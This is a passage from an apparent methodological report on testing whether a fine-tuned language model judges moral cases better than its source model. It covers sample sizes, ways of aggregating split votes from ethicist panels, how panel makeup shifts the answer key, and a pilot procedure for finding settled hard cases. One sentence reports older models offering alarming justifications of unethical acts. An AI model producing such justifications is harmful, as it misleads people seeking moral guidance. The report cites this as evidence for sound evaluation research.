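The required number of cases rises steeply as the gap shrinks because it is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. When the gap shrinks by a third, the tester needs more than twice as many cases, even before allowing for the greater random variation in scores nearer 50 percent.

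A paired test gives both models the same cases and compares their verdicts case by case. This removes much of the luck in which cases each model receives. Only cases where the verdicts differ can help to separate the models, and if the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of the two verdicts then matches the key.

A student will probably agree with its generator on most cases, since fine-tuning starts from the same model, so a paired test is the natural choice. If the models differ on 15 cases in every 100, with the student right on ten of them and the generator on five, a paired test needs about 470 cases with a perfect key. With the 70 percent panel, the student would match the key on about 9.2 of the 15 and the generator on 5.8, and the test would need about 1,030 cases.

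The saving is smaller when the models often disagree. If their errors were unrelated, they would give different verdicts on 35 percent of cases, and a paired test would need about 1,100 cases with a perfect key and 2,400 with the 70 percent panel. With the panel, the paired test still needs fewer cases than the unpaired test because any mistake in the key affects both models.

A test with 100 cases is small by these standards. If a student scores 76 and its generator 70, the student might have matched the panel on ten cases that the generator missed, and missed four that the generator matched. Fourteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18 percent of the time.

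If ethicists' time is the main expense, the tester may do better to collect fewer votes per case on more cases. An unpaired test against the 70 percent panel needs about 15,000 votes for each model's set of cases, five on each of 3,000. With one ethicist per case, it would need only about 9,300 votes, on 9,300 cases. The drawbacks are that someone has to write three times as many cases, a perfect model's expected score would be only 70 percent, and the tester can't measure agreement from one vote per case.

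So far the key's mistakes have only narrowed the gap between the two models, because they fall on both at random. Mistakes that favor one model can put the wrong one ahead. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) used noisy labels to choose the best model from each of 18 collections, then checked each choice against the correct labels. The chosen model was always less accurate than the best one, by between 1 and 16 percentage points. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gradually removed correctly labeled images from a test so that mislabeled ones made up a growing share. Past a certain point, some models that had ranked higher on the original labels ranked lower on the corrected ones. Adding more cases does not correct a wrong ranking and only makes the tester more confident in it.

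### Where the assumptions fail in ethics

Some moral cases are harder than others. Suppose every ethicist is right on half the cases and guesses at random on the other half. Pairwise agreement is 100 percent on the easy half and 50 percent on the hard half, or 75 percent overall. From this, the formula gives an accuracy of 85 percent for each ethicist and a ceiling of 97.5 percent for a panel of five, but the ethicists and their majority verdict are both right only 75 percent of the time. A tester can reduce this error by calculating agreement separately for easier and harder cases, but has to sort the cases without using the votes that measure agreement.

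Errors that ethicists share, whether from a common school of thought or from the order of the cases, also violate the assumption of independence. They raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, so the formula will again overestimate the ceiling.

A model may share the panel's errors too, especially if it learned from writing by people with the same outlook. Xu and colleagues proved that a model's score against the key cannot exceed its true accuracy if, when the key is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the key's mistake. On a yes-or-no test, this means the model must be right on at least half of the cases the panel gets wrong. Nobody can check this without knowing which cases those are. A model that copied the majority of the 70 percent panel would score 100 percent while being right 83.7 percent of the time.

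The assumption that every case has one right answer is the most doubtful. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva hold that "correctness" is undefined in moral judgment. Moral realists would object, but even they can accept that some cases have two permissible answers. Ethicists with settled views who divide 70 to 30 on every case would produce the same pattern of votes, and the same 58 percent pairwise agreement, as ethicists who are all trying to find one right answer and each succeed 70 percent of the time.

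The table still applies if there is no right answer, but its figures mean something different. When 70 percent of ethicists hold one view, a randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority for that view 83.7 percent of the time. The ceiling is then the expected score of a model that always gives the profession's most common verdict, and a model that scores lower may simply agree more often with the other 30 percent.

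## Turning split votes into an answer key

When a panel splits, the tester still has to decide which answers earn a point. Different scoring rules can rank the same two models differently, even with the same votes and the same model answers.

Suppose five ethicists, A to E, judge two cases. In the farm case, a woman who promised her dying father she would never sell the family farm now wants to sell it to pay for her son's education. A, B and C answer "permissible", while D and E answer "wrong". In the nurse case, a patient with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died years ago, and a nurse calms her by saying he is on his way. Only E answers "wrong".

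The generator answers "wrong" on the farm case and "permissible" on the nurse case. The student gives the opposite answers.

| Rule | Farm case (3-2) | Nurse case (4-1) | Generator | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | permissible | permissible | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Four-fifths supermajority | not scored | permissible | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Discussion until agreement | whichever side prevails | permissible | 1 or 2 of 2 | 1 or 0 of 2 |
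| Weighting by estimated reliability | wrong | permissible | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Credit in proportion to votes | 60% / 40% | 80% / 20% | 1.2 of 2 | 0.8 of 2 |
| Every defensible answer | both | permissible | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The rows for discussion, weighting and defensible answers rest on further assumptions about the panel, given below.

### Majority vote and supermajority

The models tie under majority voting because each sides with the majority once. But the two votes are not equally good evidence. If each ethicist is right with probability p, independently of the others, and both answers are equally likely at the outset, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

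1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵈ).

This formula comes from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Only the majority's lead in votes matters, not the size of the panel. With p at 70 percent, an 8-6 vote is right 84.5 percent of the time, the same as a 2-0 vote. An 8-7 vote is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a 3-2 vote.

A close vote can be even less reliable if one answer is much more common. Suppose "permissible" is the right answer to 80 percent of the cases in a test. A 3-2 vote for "wrong" is mistaken about 63 percent of the time, because a one-vote lead is too little evidence to outweigh the rarity of wrong actions in the test. A 4-1 vote for "wrong" is right about 76 percent of the time.

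A supermajority rule avoids close votes by scoring only the cases on which, say, four-fifths of the panel agree. If the ethicists are each right 70 percent of the time and both answers are equally common, only 56 percent of cases pass, but the key is right on 94.5 percent of them, compared with 83.7 percent of all cases under majority voting. In the example, the tester drops the farm case and the generator wins on the nurse case alone.

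### Discussion until the panel agrees

Researchers testing medical AI often let the experts talk until they agree. *From risk classification to clinical action* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test five chatbots on preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Five clinicians from fields such as wound care, vascular care and nursing judged 20 real cases. They first voted separately, and all five agreed on each patient's risk category, which a published guideline sets largely by rule.

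The clinicians agreed less about whether and how to refer patients to a specialist. Choosing among four levels of referral, they were unanimous on 11 patients, split 4-1 on four, and split 3-2 on five. Pairwise agreement was 77 percent and kappa was about 0.57. The clinicians then met and settled every difference, and the team fixed the answer key before collecting any of the chatbots' answers.

The chatbots matched the answer key on whether to refer the patient in 89 of 100 answers. One patient on whom the experts had split 3-2 had a callus, and the settled key made a specialist visit optional if the callus persisted or got worse. Three of the five chatbots recommended a routine visit and lost the point. If the two outvoted experts, both experienced clinicians, had also wanted a routine visit, these chatbots lost the point for agreeing with them.

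But close votes did not generally predict the chatbots' mistakes. All five chatbots matched the key on the other four patients on whom the experts split 3-2, and they did worst on a patient on whom the experts all agreed. With only 20 patients this is weak evidence, but it suggests testers can't simply attribute a model's mismatches to hard cases.

Discussion has a good chance of improving a medical key, because one clinician may have missed a test result or may know that the local clinic has no vascular surgeon. Researchers could also follow similar patients to see who develops an ulcer. Even so, Wen and colleagues do not treat agreement with the key as proof that a referral is clinically correct.

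An ethics panel can correct misreadings in the same way, but D and E may believe that a promise to a dying person is binding even when breaking it would do more good. More facts about the son's education will not resolve that objection.

Argument can still move people on matters of principle, especially when they disagree about what a shared principle implies. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives an example from the trolley cases. Followers of Kant object to pushing the man off the footbridge because it uses him as a means to an end. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that turning the switch also, in one sense, uses the person on the side track as a means, so a Kantian should reject both. This argument might lead a Kantian who had accepted turning the switch to change their verdict, or to look for a relevant difference between the cases and find one.

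If no argument persuades anyone, then in a panel that has to agree, either some members must give way or everyone must compromise. D and E might accept "permissible, but only if she has tried every other source of money". No member chose that verdict at first, and a model that had to answer yes or no could not have given it.

The models' scores would then depend on which members gave way. If D and E did, the models would tie at one point each, but if A, B and C did, the generator would win 2-0. Members could give way to a senior colleague's confidence as easily as to a good argument.

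Discussion also makes the key look more certain than it is. If the two dissenters in a 3-2 vote give way for the sake of agreement, the verdict is no more reliable than the original vote, but a reader who sees only the final key cannot tell it from a verdict that all five members reached independently. Wen and colleagues recommend that future studies keep the initial votes and also report how often models match the initial majority. Researchers testing moral judgment could go further and leave a case unsettled when the members agree on the facts and nobody has changed their mind.

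### Weighting members by estimated reliability

A majority vote counts all ethicists equally, though some may judge better than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability and the right answers together, without knowing any answers in advance. According to *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), many researchers still use it as the baseline for newer methods.

*DAiSEE* (2016), whose makers used the method to label video clips for states such as boredom and engagement, lists the steps. For an ethics panel they would be:

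1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each ethicist differs from the provisional answers, separately for the cases where that answer is "permissible" and those where it is "wrong".
3. Work out the most probable answer to each case again, giving more weight to the ethicists with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

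Suppose the figures settle at 60 percent reliability for A, B and C and 90 percent for D and E, whichever verdict is right. Suppose also that both verdicts are equally common. If selling the farm is permissible, A, B and C were right and D and E were wrong, and the chance of this vote is 0.6³ × 0.1², or about 0.002. If selling it is wrong, the chance is 0.4³ × 0.9², or about 0.052. The vote is 24 times as likely if the sale is wrong, so the method gives "wrong" a probability of 96 percent and overturns the majority.

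In the nurse case, D and E are equally reliable and disagree, so their votes cancel out. The other three votes give "permissible" a probability of 77 percent. The generator therefore matches both answers, and the student matches neither.

The method can improve on a majority vote when raters make different kinds of mistakes. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes its weakness as "a popularity contest for labels". The method estimates each rater's reliability from how well they agree with the others. This works if errors are scattered, since careless raters will disagree with everyone, including one another, but it fails if the panel divides into camps.

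Suppose A, B and C are consequentialists and D and E are deontologists. All five agree on 70 cases out of 100, and they split by school on the other 30. The provisional answer always matches the consequentialists' verdict, so step 2 gives them a perfect record and gives D and E a reliability of about 70 percent. Even if the tester caps reliability at 99 percent, step 3 gives odds of about 178,000 to 1 in favor of the consequentialists' verdict on every contested case. The method turns a 3-2 dispute over principle into near-certainty because it treats the verdicts of three people applying the same theory as three independent judgments.

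Researchers in other fields can guard against this by starting from answers they trust. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to anchor its method before applying it to labels from two language models. Someone testing moral judgment has no such answers for contested cases. They could use easy cases, but an ethicist who knows that torture for fun is wrong may still judge deathbed promises badly.

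A later method called GLAD also estimates how difficult each case is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the rater's ability multiplied by the easiness of the case, so even an able rater only guesses on the hardest cases. This is more realistic for ethics than assuming the same error rate for every case. But GLAD still assumes that each case has one right answer, and it would treat the farm case as difficult even if all five ethicists found it easy but held different principles.

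### Scoring against the full spread of votes

The tester can also keep the votes as they are and give each answer credit equal to the share of the panel that chose it. The generator earns 0.4 on the farm case and 0.8 on the nurse case, while the student earns 0.6 and 0.2. Each score is the probability that the answer matches that of an ethicist drawn at random from the panel.

A model cannot get full marks on a split case. The highest possible total here is 1.4, for siding with the majority both times, so the tester should report that maximum alongside the scores. The generator scored about 86 percent of the maximum and the student 57 percent. The student loses more points for disagreeing with four ethicists than the generator does for disagreeing with three, whereas a majority vote would penalize them equally.

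In another version, the tester puts each case to the model many times and checks whether its answers split in the same proportions as the panel's. A model that answers "permissible" six times out of ten on the farm case matches the panel exactly. But under proportional credit it would average 0.52 on that case, less than the 0.6 it would get by always answering "permissible".

The two versions therefore reward different behavior, and matching the spread of votes is an odd goal for a model that gives advice. Two women with the same promise and the same farm could get opposite advice by chance. It makes more sense to ask the model to estimate how the panel would vote. This tests whether it can identify what ethicists find controversial, but a model could do this well and still give poor advice.

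Five votes also give only a rough picture of a profession's views. If ethicists as a whole were evenly divided over a case, three panels in eight would still vote 4-1 or 5-0. A tester who wants to score a machine against the spread of opinion needs a much larger panel than one who needs only the majority view.

### Accepting every defensible answer

An ethicist can choose one verdict and still think a reasonable colleague could choose the other. The tester can allow for this by asking panel members which verdict they would give and, separately, which verdicts they find defensible. The key then includes every verdict that at least a fixed share of the panel, such as three-fifths, finds defensible.

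Suppose all five ethicists find "permissible" defensible in both cases. Four of them also find "wrong" defensible in the farm case, but only E finds it defensible in the nurse case. Both answers then count as correct in the farm case, and only "permissible" counts in the nurse case. The generator scores 2 and the student scores 1. If the tester lowered the threshold to one-fifth, E alone could make "wrong" acceptable in the nurse case, and both models would score 2. The tester therefore has to set the threshold before seeing any model's answers.

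The foot-care panel did something similar for the choice of specialist. Its key listed the acceptable specialties for each patient who needed a referral, and the chatbots named one of them in 68 of 75 answers. Wen and colleagues also think future tests should distinguish unsafe decisions from reasonable alternatives. In ethics, this would mean counting how often a model gives an answer the panel considers indefensible. That is probably a fairer measure than how often its answer matches that of a narrow majority.

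On a yes-or-no test, a case that accepts both answers gives every model a point, so it cannot separate a good model from a bad one. If half the cases are like this, a model that guesses at random scores 75 percent on average. The tester should report how many cases have only one acceptable answer and give the score on those cases separately.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently and are usually right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) adds that they must be equally competent and that each must choose one of exactly two options. Independence rules out outside influences as well as influence between voters, so two ethicists who studied under the same supervisor violate it even if they have never discussed the case.

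*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) includes a formula for the cost of shared error, and the mathematics is the same for human voters. Each vote depends partly on an influence common to the whole panel and partly on the individual. The table shows how often the majority of an infinitely large panel would be wrong if each member were right 70 percent of the time:

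| Share of the variation common to all members | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One-quarter | 15% |
| One-half | 23% |
| All | 30% |

If panel members always make the same mistakes, a thousand ethicists are no more accurate than one. The study also finds that unanimity can be weaker evidence than it appears when members tend to err together, because a unanimous vote may mean only that the case triggered a shared bias.

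The tester cannot work out the majority's accuracy from pairwise agreement alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Kaniovski showed that panels with the same correlation between pairs of members can have very different majority accuracy. It also describes Ladha's finding that the majority can become more accurate if groups within the electorate tend to err in opposite directions. This is an argument for recruiting ethicists from opposing schools, even though they will agree less.

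### How membership changes the key

Religion shows how much a shared outlook can matter. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 10 percent of atheists and 60.5 percent of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible. Imagine a tester who draws a panel of five from these scholars and takes the majority verdict, with anyone who did not disagree counting as a vote for "permissible". The chance that the answer key will say "permissible" depends on the mix:

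| Panel | Chance that the key says "permissible" |
|---|---|
| 5 atheists | 99.1% |
| 4 atheists, 1 theist | 96.7% |
| 3 atheists, 2 theists | 88.7% |
| 2 atheists, 3 theists | 69.3% |
| 1 atheist, 4 theists | 48.2% |
| 5 theists | 30.9% |

For the panel of five atheists, the calculation adds the chances that five, four or three members do not disagree: 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1². A model that always answers "permissible" would almost certainly earn the point with the atheist panel and probably lose it with the theist panel.

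Even under a supermajority rule, the answer key would depend on who is on the panel. About 92 percent of all-atheist panels and 43 percent of all-theist panels would reach four-fifths agreement on the abortion case. Among the all-theist panels that did, the agreed answer would be "impermissible" about 80 percent of the time.

A panel can easily be unbalanced by accident. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 18.9 percent of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward theism. About 35 percent of five-member panels drawn at random from such a group would have no theist. Views on abortion tended to go with views on God in the survey, although religion explains little of philosophers' disagreement overall.

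The answer key also depends on which specialists the tester recruits. Bourget and Chalmers cite a study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which 60 percent of ethicists and 45 percent of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. At those rates, a panel of five ethicists would have a majority against eating meat about 68 percent of the time, and a panel of five other philosophers about 41 percent of the time. The gap was smaller in the PhilPapers survey, where 48.7 percent of specialists in normative ethics (the study of what makes actions right or wrong) rejected eating meat, compared with 44.9 percent of all respondents.

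### Reporting how much the panel matters

A tester can estimate how much scores depend on who is on the panel by recruiting more ethicists than one panel needs and redrawing the panel many times. A pool of 15 ethicists yields 3,003 different panels of five. For each panel, the tester makes a new answer key and rescores both models. The report should give the range of each model's scores and the share of panels on which the student beats the generator. A six-point lead that holds on 97 percent of panels is much better evidence than one that holds on 60 percent.

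If there are only five ethicists, the tester can form new panels by drawing five times from the same group, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In the example, about 32 percent of these panels would reverse the verdict on the farm and 6 percent would reverse the verdict on the nurse. The generator would beat the student on 26 percent of the panels and tie with it on the rest.

The tester should redraw whole people rather than separate votes, to keep the links between each person's verdicts. If the tester drew new votes for each case independently, the student would appear to win about 4 percent of the time. That can't happen with these five ethicists, because the only one who condemns the nurse's lie also condemns the sale of the farm.

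Redrawing from the pool cannot show how scores would change if missing ethicists were included. A pool of fifteen atheists, for example, would produce a narrow range of scores on abortion, which could mislead the tester. The tester should therefore also make a separate key for each school of thought and, where relevant, for religious and nonreligious members.

Suppose the student beats the generator 76 to 70 on the whole panel's key. If it leads 82 to 70 on the consequentialists' key but trails 68 to 71 on the deontologists', training has probably moved it toward consequentialism. If it leads by about six points on both, the result does not depend on which school has more seats on the panel.

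These comparisons need enough people in each group, because a key based on two or three ethicists will be unstable. A random pool of 15 would include only about three theists, so the tester may have to recruit more and then give each of them less weight in the overall score. Many ethicists combine theories or reject all the standard ones, and the tester should report their verdicts separately instead of assigning these ethicists to a school. Asking members about theory and religion after they vote is safer, since someone who has just declared themselves a deontologist may feel obliged to answer like one.

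## Finding enough cases on which ethicists agree

A tester can avoid most disputes over split votes by scoring only consensus cases, meaning cases where the panel's agreement passes a threshold fixed in advance. The tester then has to find enough consensus cases that are also difficult, because a case that every model gets right does not help distinguish between models.

### A count from three surveys

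The surveys of philosophers and bioethicists give a rough idea of how often a large majority of ethicists favors one answer. The table below counts questions about whether a particular act, practice or policy is right, and leaves out questions about moral theory. The PhilPapers figures come from the full results for all 100 questions. The figures for the Views in Bioethics Survey come from summaries and commentaries that cover only some of its 29 questions, and those for the journal survey come from the comparison by Räsänen and colleagues, which covers only some of their 60 statements.

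| Survey | Questions counted | Reach 80% | Reach 90% | Reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers 2020 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Views in Bioethics | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Journal survey | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The count merges degrees of support, such as "fully agree" and "mostly agree" in the journal survey. As before, it treats everyone in the US survey who did not call a practice permissible as thinking it impermissible. These choices affect the result. In the journal survey, 50 percent fully agreed that abortion is permissible and another 27.5 percent mostly agreed, so a tester who counted only full agreement would find an even split.

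Only the statement about a patient's right to refuse treatment reached 90 percent, with 95 percent. The similar question in the US survey would probably reach at least 80 percent, but the table omits it because the summaries give no percentage.

The 27 questions also overlap. Abortion appears in all three surveys, and agreement on it reaches 80 percent in two of them. Capital punishment appears in two surveys and reaches that level in one. A tester who relied on a single survey could classify either issue differently depending on which survey they chose.

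Agreement on one issue may not extend to a similar one. Of the scholars in the journal survey, 81 percent thought medical staff should be free to refuse to take part in euthanasia or assisted suicide on grounds of conscience, but only 60.5 percent thought the same about abortion. A tester who wrote a case about each issue, assuming that staff may follow their conscience in both, would have one consensus case and one disputed case.

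Ethics is not unusually contentious for philosophy. Of the 98 PhilPapers questions in the standard format, abortion was the only one on which at least 80 percent of philosophers agreed. Slightly fewer, 79.5 percent, accepted that there is an external world we can know about. If we exclude people who gave an answer other than the two standard ones, the trolley problem (82.7 percent) and capital punishment (80.9 percent) also reach 80 percent.

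### How far to trust the count

Several of these questions pass only narrowly. With 200 respondents, the margin of error on a figure near 80 percent is about five points, so four of the seven statements that passed in the journal survey might not pass in a larger sample. In the US survey, 82 percent accepted selecting embryos to avoid a somewhat painful condition. Schonfeld notes that the published analysis covered only 515 of the respondents. That gives a margin of about three points, so this question might not pass in a larger sample either.

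The samples may also have missed people who disagree. In a commentary, Bernard Lo of the University of California San Francisco points out that the US survey left out many bioethicists, including religious ones, who work in hospitals, colleges and places of worship. He thinks it may therefore understate strong opposition to abortion, embryo selection and assisted dying. If a quarter of the profession were missing from the sample and 55 percent of that quarter accepted abortion, overall support would be 79 percent rather than 87.

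But the surveys focus on contested issues, which probably causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Across the full range of moral questions, consensus must be much more common than 11 in 27.

Testers still need evidence that ethicists agree about a particular case, because a person who feels sure that every colleague agrees may not have met the ones who don't. Some members of the bioethics society that Schonfeld led wanted it to condemn what they saw as clear wrongs, such as treating addiction as a crime. She replied that the values behind such positions are neither universal nor obvious.

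Studies of specific cases suggest how many might qualify. One in seven cases did in the 1993 survey of ethics consultants, as did about a quarter of Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas if 22 votes out of 25 are enough. A writer who aimed for agreement could presumably raise the proportion, but those cases would tend to be easier.

### Why easy cases cannot rank strong models

Suppose fine-tuning removes a third of a generator's mistakes. On hard cases, the student might score 80 percent where the generator scored 70. On easy cases, the student might score 98 percent where the generator scored 97. The table shows how many cases an unpaired test would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting each difference, if the answer key is perfect.

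| Generator | Student | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | about 290 |
| 85% | 90% | about 680 |
| 94% | 96% | about 1,860 |
| 97% | 98% | about 3,800 |

The proportional improvement is the same in every row, but the last row requires 13 times as many cases as the first. The gap between the models is a tenth as large in the last row, which by itself would require 100 times as many cases. Scores near 100 percent vary less by chance, which offsets most of that increase.

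A paired test reduces the number of cases needed. If the student is right on 2 percent of cases that the generator misses, and wrong on 1 percent that the generator gets right, the tester needs about 2,350 cases. If the student makes no new mistakes and the net gain is still 1 percentage point, the tester needs about 800.

Mistakes in the answer key do more damage when models score this high. With a perfect key, an unpaired test needs about 3,800 cases to distinguish a model that is right 98 percent of the time from one that is right 97 percent of the time. If the key is wrong on just 2 percent of cases, about as many as the better model gets wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to the models', the test needs about 7,200 cases. Having five ethicists vote on each of those cases would take 36,000 votes in total.

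### ETHICS and MoralChoice

Earlier datasets also required a choice between clear cases and difficult ones. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They wanted to test models on widely shared moral judgments, so they avoided dilemmas and kept examples on which annotators agreed. For longer stories, they used Reddit posts about personal disputes and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. The annotators and voters were members of the public, not ethicists.

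Language models of the time did poorly on many of these examples. A harder test set was filtered for examples that models tended to get wrong. The model RoBERTa-large scored about 90 percent on the ordinary commonsense test and 63 percent on the filtered one. This showed that people can agree about a case that a model gets wrong.

Filtering of this kind tends to collect mistaken labels as well as hard cases. If 20 of 1,000 cases have the wrong label and a model is right 95 percent of the time, the model's answer will differ from the label in about 68 cases, 49 because the model is wrong and 19 because the label is wrong. A tester who kept only these 68 cases would raise the share of wrong labels from 2 percent to 28 percent. Someone needs to check the labels again after filtering.

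In *Despite "Super-Human" Performance, Current LLMs Are Unsuited for Decisions About Ethics and Safety*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) showed how misleading a high score could be. With a new prompting method, they got a language model to outperform people on part of the ETHICS benchmark. But the model's mistakes were unlike human ones. The researchers could easily write examples that it got wrong, and could reverse its verdict on existing examples with slight changes. When asked to explain their reasoning, models often gave alarming justifications of unethical acts.

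An average score hides such failures because it depends on which cases are in the test. A model can answer 98 percent of ordinary examples correctly and still fail on an unusual kind of case that the test hardly covers. The models that Albrecht and colleagues tested are now very old, so their results are weak evidence of how often today's models make these mistakes, but their objection to relying on an average still applies.

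Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) separated clear cases from unclear ones in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their dataset, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They tested 28 language models on both kinds. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, although some still showed firm preferences.

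Neither half of MoralChoice would help much in showing that a student judges better than its generator. The clear half has fewer than a fifth of the cases needed to distinguish 98 percent accuracy from 97 percent in an unpaired test, and the cases in the ambiguous half have no verdict that a tester could count as correct.

Models soon improved on ETHICS too. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, and concluded that learning common human values is not the hard problem for AI ethics. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Judging from general progress rather than measured results, today's leading models probably get nearly all the clear cases in both datasets right. Some of their remaining mistakes are probably due to the labels.

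### Hard cases with settled answers

Some cases fall between the easy ones and the disputed ones. Ethicists agree about them, but models often get them wrong. One way to write such cases is to start from a principle that ethicists share and make it hard to see how the principle applies.

Suppose a woman with kidney failure has refused dialysis. Early in her notes, two doctors record that she understands the decision and is capable of making it. Later notes describe her as confused, but only during a fever that has since passed. She still refuses. Her son, a doctor, says that dialysis would give her several good years and that she would be grateful afterwards. May the hospital treat her against her will?

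Most ethicists would probably say no, because nearly all accept that a capable patient may refuse treatment. A model might give too much weight to her confusion, her son's expertise or the years she could gain. The tester can write a second version in which she was already confused when she first refused and has not recovered. If ethicists agree that treatment is permissible in this version, a model has to notice the difference to get both cases right. Such pairs also keep one verdict from dominating the answer key.

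This could be seen as a test of reading rather than moral judgment, though noticing what matters in a situation is arguably part of judging it well. To help tell the two apart, the tester can separately ask the model whether the woman was capable of deciding when she refused. If the model answers this correctly but still says the hospital may treat her, it has understood the facts and misjudged the case. If it gets both wrong, it may have misread the case.

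Cases might also come from issues on which ethicists agree with one another but not with the public. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, notes that most bioethicists oppose payment for organs, while half the US public supports it. A model that learned mainly from popular opinion might do badly on such cases, and training on more expert reasoning might help.

These cases are useful only if the ethicists are right, or at least more likely to be right than the public. Gregg thinks they often are, because they know the relevant theory and evidence, have practice at balancing competing values, and can be freer from emotional bias. His argument is plausible for questions that depend on medical facts. But he does not test whether bioethicists are less biased, and the experiments on the order and wording of cases give some reason to doubt it. If bioethicists agree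 about organ sales mainly because they share an outlook, the test would reward models for adopting that outlook. Cases about refusing treatment are safer to use because agreement on them is stronger.

### Running a pilot

Writers cannot tell in advance which cases will be both settled and hard, so the tester needs a pilot, a trial round in which models and ethicists judge a large number of candidates. Computer time is cheap and ethicists' time is expensive, so it makes sense to begin with the models:

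1. Write the candidate cases, state all the relevant facts, and record the intended verdict for each.
2. Put each case to a reference model several times, and set aside those on which it reliably gives the intended verdict.
3. Have five ethicists judge each remaining case alone, with "it depends" as one of the options, and keep the cases on which all five agree.
4. Have 20 other ethicists judge the cases that are left, and keep those on which at least 18 of them give the same verdict as the first five.

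The reference model should be a third model, preferably from another developer, rather than the generator or the student. Suppose the generator and the student each get 20 of 100 cases wrong, including ten that both get wrong. If the tester used the generator as the reference model and kept only the 20 cases it got wrong, the generator would score zero and the student 50 percent, even though they did equally well on the full set. Two or three reference models are better still, in case one shares the generator's weaknesses.

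The second vote is necessary because five people often agree by chance. Suppose the tester starts with 1,000 candidate cases. Ninety-five percent of ethicists would give the same verdict on 250 of them, and ethicists would split 70 to 30 on the other 750. The reference model gives a verdict other than the intended one on a fifth of the settled cases and half of the divided ones. The table shows how many cases of each kind would remain on average.

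| Stage | Settled cases | Divided cases | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Hard for the reference model | 50 | 375 | 12% |
| All five ethicists agree | 39 | 64 | 38% |
| At least 18 of 20 others agree with them | 36 | 2 | 94% |

At first, selecting difficult cases makes the set worse, because models depart from the intended verdict more often when ethicists are divided. Almost a third of ethicists would still dissent on most of the cases that pass the first vote unanimously. A tester who stopped there would report unanimous agreement on every case, but the answer key would be largely unreliable.

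The second vote removes nearly all the divided cases because 18 of 20 ethicists are unlikely to agree on one of them. The second group must not know how the first group voted. The tester should also report the second group's agreement alone, since the first group's agreement is 100 percent by design.

### How many cases to collect

The number of cases a tester needs depends on how much better the student is than the generator. For example, a student might score 76 percent and a generator 70, with the student correcting ten of the generator's answers in every 100 cases and getting four wrong that the generator got right. With a reliable key, a paired test needs about 300 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

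The pilot in the table produces 38 usable cases per 1,000 candidates, so the tester would have to write about 7,900 candidates to get 300 usable cases. The next table repeats the calculation for a more favorable and a less favorable starting set. In each row, half the divided cases are hard for the reference model.

| Candidates that are settled | Settled cases that are hard | Candidates needed | Ethicists' votes | Final cases that are settled |
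|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | about 2,800 | about 14,000 | 99% |
| 25% | 20% | about 7,900 | about 33,000 | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | about 30,000 | about 122,000 | 73% |

These percentages are assumptions, which a tester could replace with measured ones after a trial of a few hundred cases. The share of settled cases that are hard is more difficult to guess, and it will fall as models improve, so a set that works today may be too easy for the next generation.

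The 33,000 votes in the middle row would take 1,100 hours of ethicists' time at two minutes each, and careful judgments would take longer. The tester can avoid about a third of the votes by ending the vote on each case once it fails. In the first round, a case fails as soon as two ethicists disagree. In the second, it fails at the third dissent, which comes after about ten votes on average if the case divides ethicists 70 to 30.

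Better candidate cases reduce the number of votes even further, by more than half between the middle row and the top one. To improve a case, the tester could ask the ethicists in an early round why they disagreed, and then supply a missing fact or remove an ambiguous phrase. People who have not seen the case then need to vote on the revised version. Rewriting can also make the right answer too obvious, so the reference model has to judge the new version as well.

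The tester should publish how many cases dropped out at each stage. If 300 of 7,900 cases remain, a better score on them is evidence about how well a model handles hard cases with settled answers, which may be a small share of the moral questions people ask a model.

The excluded cases are still useful. Testers can use the easy ones to check whether fine-tuning has made a model worse, and about 130 of them give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in its score from 98 percent to 90. The disputed cases have no single verdict to score against, but testers can use expert rubrics to assess how a model reasons about them.

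## Scoring the reasoning when verdicts differ

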